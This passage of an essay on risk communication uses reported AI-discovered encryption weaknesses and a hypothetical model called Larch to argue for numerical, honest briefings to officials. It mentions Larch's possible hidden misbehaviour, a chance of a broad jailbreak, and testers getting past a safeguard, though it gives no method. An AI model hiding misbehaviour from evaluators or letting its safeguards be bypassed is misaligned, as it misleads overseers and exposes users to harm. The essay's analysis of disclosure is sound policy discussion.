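Much of the confusion had begun three days earlier, when the US government announced the same discoveries. In a joint statement with two other federal bodies, the NSA said recent advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in question. Read literally, that allows for a threat that is immediate but limited, or widespread but not immediate. The same day, the NSA separately told the operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). In that second notice, the NSA called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, "a significant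 threat" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two messages, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

The messages may well be compatible. The second notice warned that adversaries already collect encrypted information to read later. Military information that must stay secret for thirty years is therefore at risk today, even if nobody can break the encryption until 2030, while most bank passwords will have changed by then. With one sentence explaining this, each reader would have known which message applied to them.

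British officials confirmed the discovery and saw "no immediate threat". Reporters had to convey both the reassurance and the urgency. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) wrote that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still wanted businesses to move quickly. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) interpreted the companies' later statement in much the same way.

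*Bitcoin Crashes as NSA Sparks Fears of Crypto Apocalypse* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that bitcoin, which depends on cryptography to prove ownership, fell by more than 10% on 3 December to below $51,000. It had already been falling for some time, so the warning may not explain the whole drop. The Rupture Brief reports that on 5 December it rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700, then lost the gain by mid-afternoon. The companies' statement did little to reassure investors, who still didn't know whether the weaknesses affected bitcoin.

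The companies and the government had good reason not to name the algorithm, since naming it would show attackers where to look, but people soon began to guess. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects the main guesses. The chief executive of Cloudflare, a large internet company that had received a briefing on the problem, advised people to assume that both main families of web encryption, RSA and elliptic curves, were affected. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda studied which algorithms the NSA's guidance singled out and inferred that the problem might be an attack on a common type of elliptic curve. *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (bloomingbit, 2026) reports that by the evening of 3 December, two sources had told the Financial Times that the research had not broken RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

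Soghoian, a specialist in privacy and security, fears that people who panic without solid information will rush their upgrades and take important systems down. The companies could have reduced that danger without naming an algorithm. For example, they might have written the following (the figures are invented for illustration): "Replace the encryption on data that must stay secret for more than five years first. It is very unlikely (5–20%) that anyone else can exploit these weaknesses within a year. Our confidence is low because we cannot see what foreign laboratories have found. We will update this estimate in March."

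The companies wrote the statement for the public after close consultation with the government about what to disclose. Senior officials may have had a much fuller account in private.

### Numbers that look too exact

A figure like "about 1%" can make a guess look like a measurement, as the robot company's 1 in 10,000 did. Critics of numerical briefings are right to worry about this, but calling the same guess "very low" doesn't improve the evidence. The vaguer wording makes it harder for the minister to notice how little evidence there is, or to compare the risk with the consequences of a delay.

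The Larch briefing gives ranges and reasons. The range matters only if it changes the best choice, and the best choice is the same anywhere between 0.25% and 4%. If the head start were best at 1% but a full delay were best at 3%, the company should tell the minister that the decision depends on a question it can't yet answer, and what another month of testing might reveal. When the company would have to invent even a range, as with Larch's possible hidden misbehaviour, it should leave the range out.

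### Leaks, politics and lawsuits

A newspaper that obtains the Larch briefing could run the headline "Minister accepted 1-in-100 risk of hospital catastrophe". An opponent could quote the 4% and leave out the rest. Officials who expect this may prefer to hear bad news by phone and keep nothing in writing.

Vague wording does not protect against this. The cryptography warnings contained no probabilities, yet bitcoin fell and details began to leak within about a day. The company should write the briefing as if it will become public and show the risks of all the options side by side, so a reader can see that holding Larch back from everyone would have left a 0.7% risk, compared with 0.4% for the head start. Some details, such as how testers got past a safeguard, should still stay in the confidential document. This won't stop someone from quoting a figure dishonestly, but the minister can at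 least publish the full comparison in reply.

Company lawyers may object that a written estimate proves the company knew about a danger. After an attack, a victim's lawyer could show a court the sentence about a 10% chance of a broad jailbreak. This legal risk is real, and it could lead a company to write less or to avoid admitting any danger.

But the company's test results and emails would probably show what it knew anyway, and a minister told only that Larch was "safe" would have good reason to feel misled. An estimate that includes its reasons and limits should also be easier to defend under the good-faith exception in California's law than a bare assurance. Governments could help by keeping such briefings confidential and by not punishing a company just for giving an honest estimate. They shouldn't promise immunity, because a company could then list every danger and release the model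 anyway.

### Officials who want a yes or no

A busy minister may just ask, "Is it safe?" The minister has to make a yes-or-no decision, and a list of ten probabilities doesn't help with that. The company can answer directly and include the condition, for example, "We think it is safe enough to release to hospitals and banks on Monday, but not to everyone until the hospitals and banks have had eight weeks to make repairs." The briefing still contains the figures in case the minister asks why.

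The company shouldn't give a plain yes, even if the minister would prefer it. In June, officials who had heard that Fable 5 was safe for general use took the first jailbreak as proof that something had gone wrong. A minister who has heard that somebody will almost certainly get a few forbidden answers out of Larch is less likely to be alarmed when it happens.

Some officials may prefer vague assurances because they can later say that nobody warned them. One of the better reasons to give a clear briefing is that it removes this excuse.

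### A seller grading its own product

Larch's developer earns money if the minister says yes, so its risk estimates may be too low even if its staff are honest. An independent body could brief the minister instead. It would have no sales to protect, and it could compare models from several companies using the same tests.

But it would know less about how the company trained Larch, and it might not have enough staff to test every model in time. It may also have interests of its own. The NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, and Soghoian writes that much of the cryptography community distrusts it. He wants NIST to speak for the government on encryption. He also cites a Reuters report that the NSA had shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography and proposed rules that would give it a "first look" at any further findings. If a company loses control of its research after disclosing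 a discovery, the next company may be slower to disclose one.

The developer and independent testers should probably both brief the minister. The developer should supply the facts and its own estimates. The testers should write down their estimates before they see the developer's, so that the developer's figures don't influence them. The minister would then get both sets of estimates on one page, with the reason for any large difference, such as the one between 10% and 25% in the Larch briefing.

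The government's cryptography statement of 2 December gave a single assessment, made "in consultation with" the companies, rather than this kind of second opinion. The agencies may have checked the findings thoroughly, but a reader can't tell whether or where their judgement differed from the companies'.
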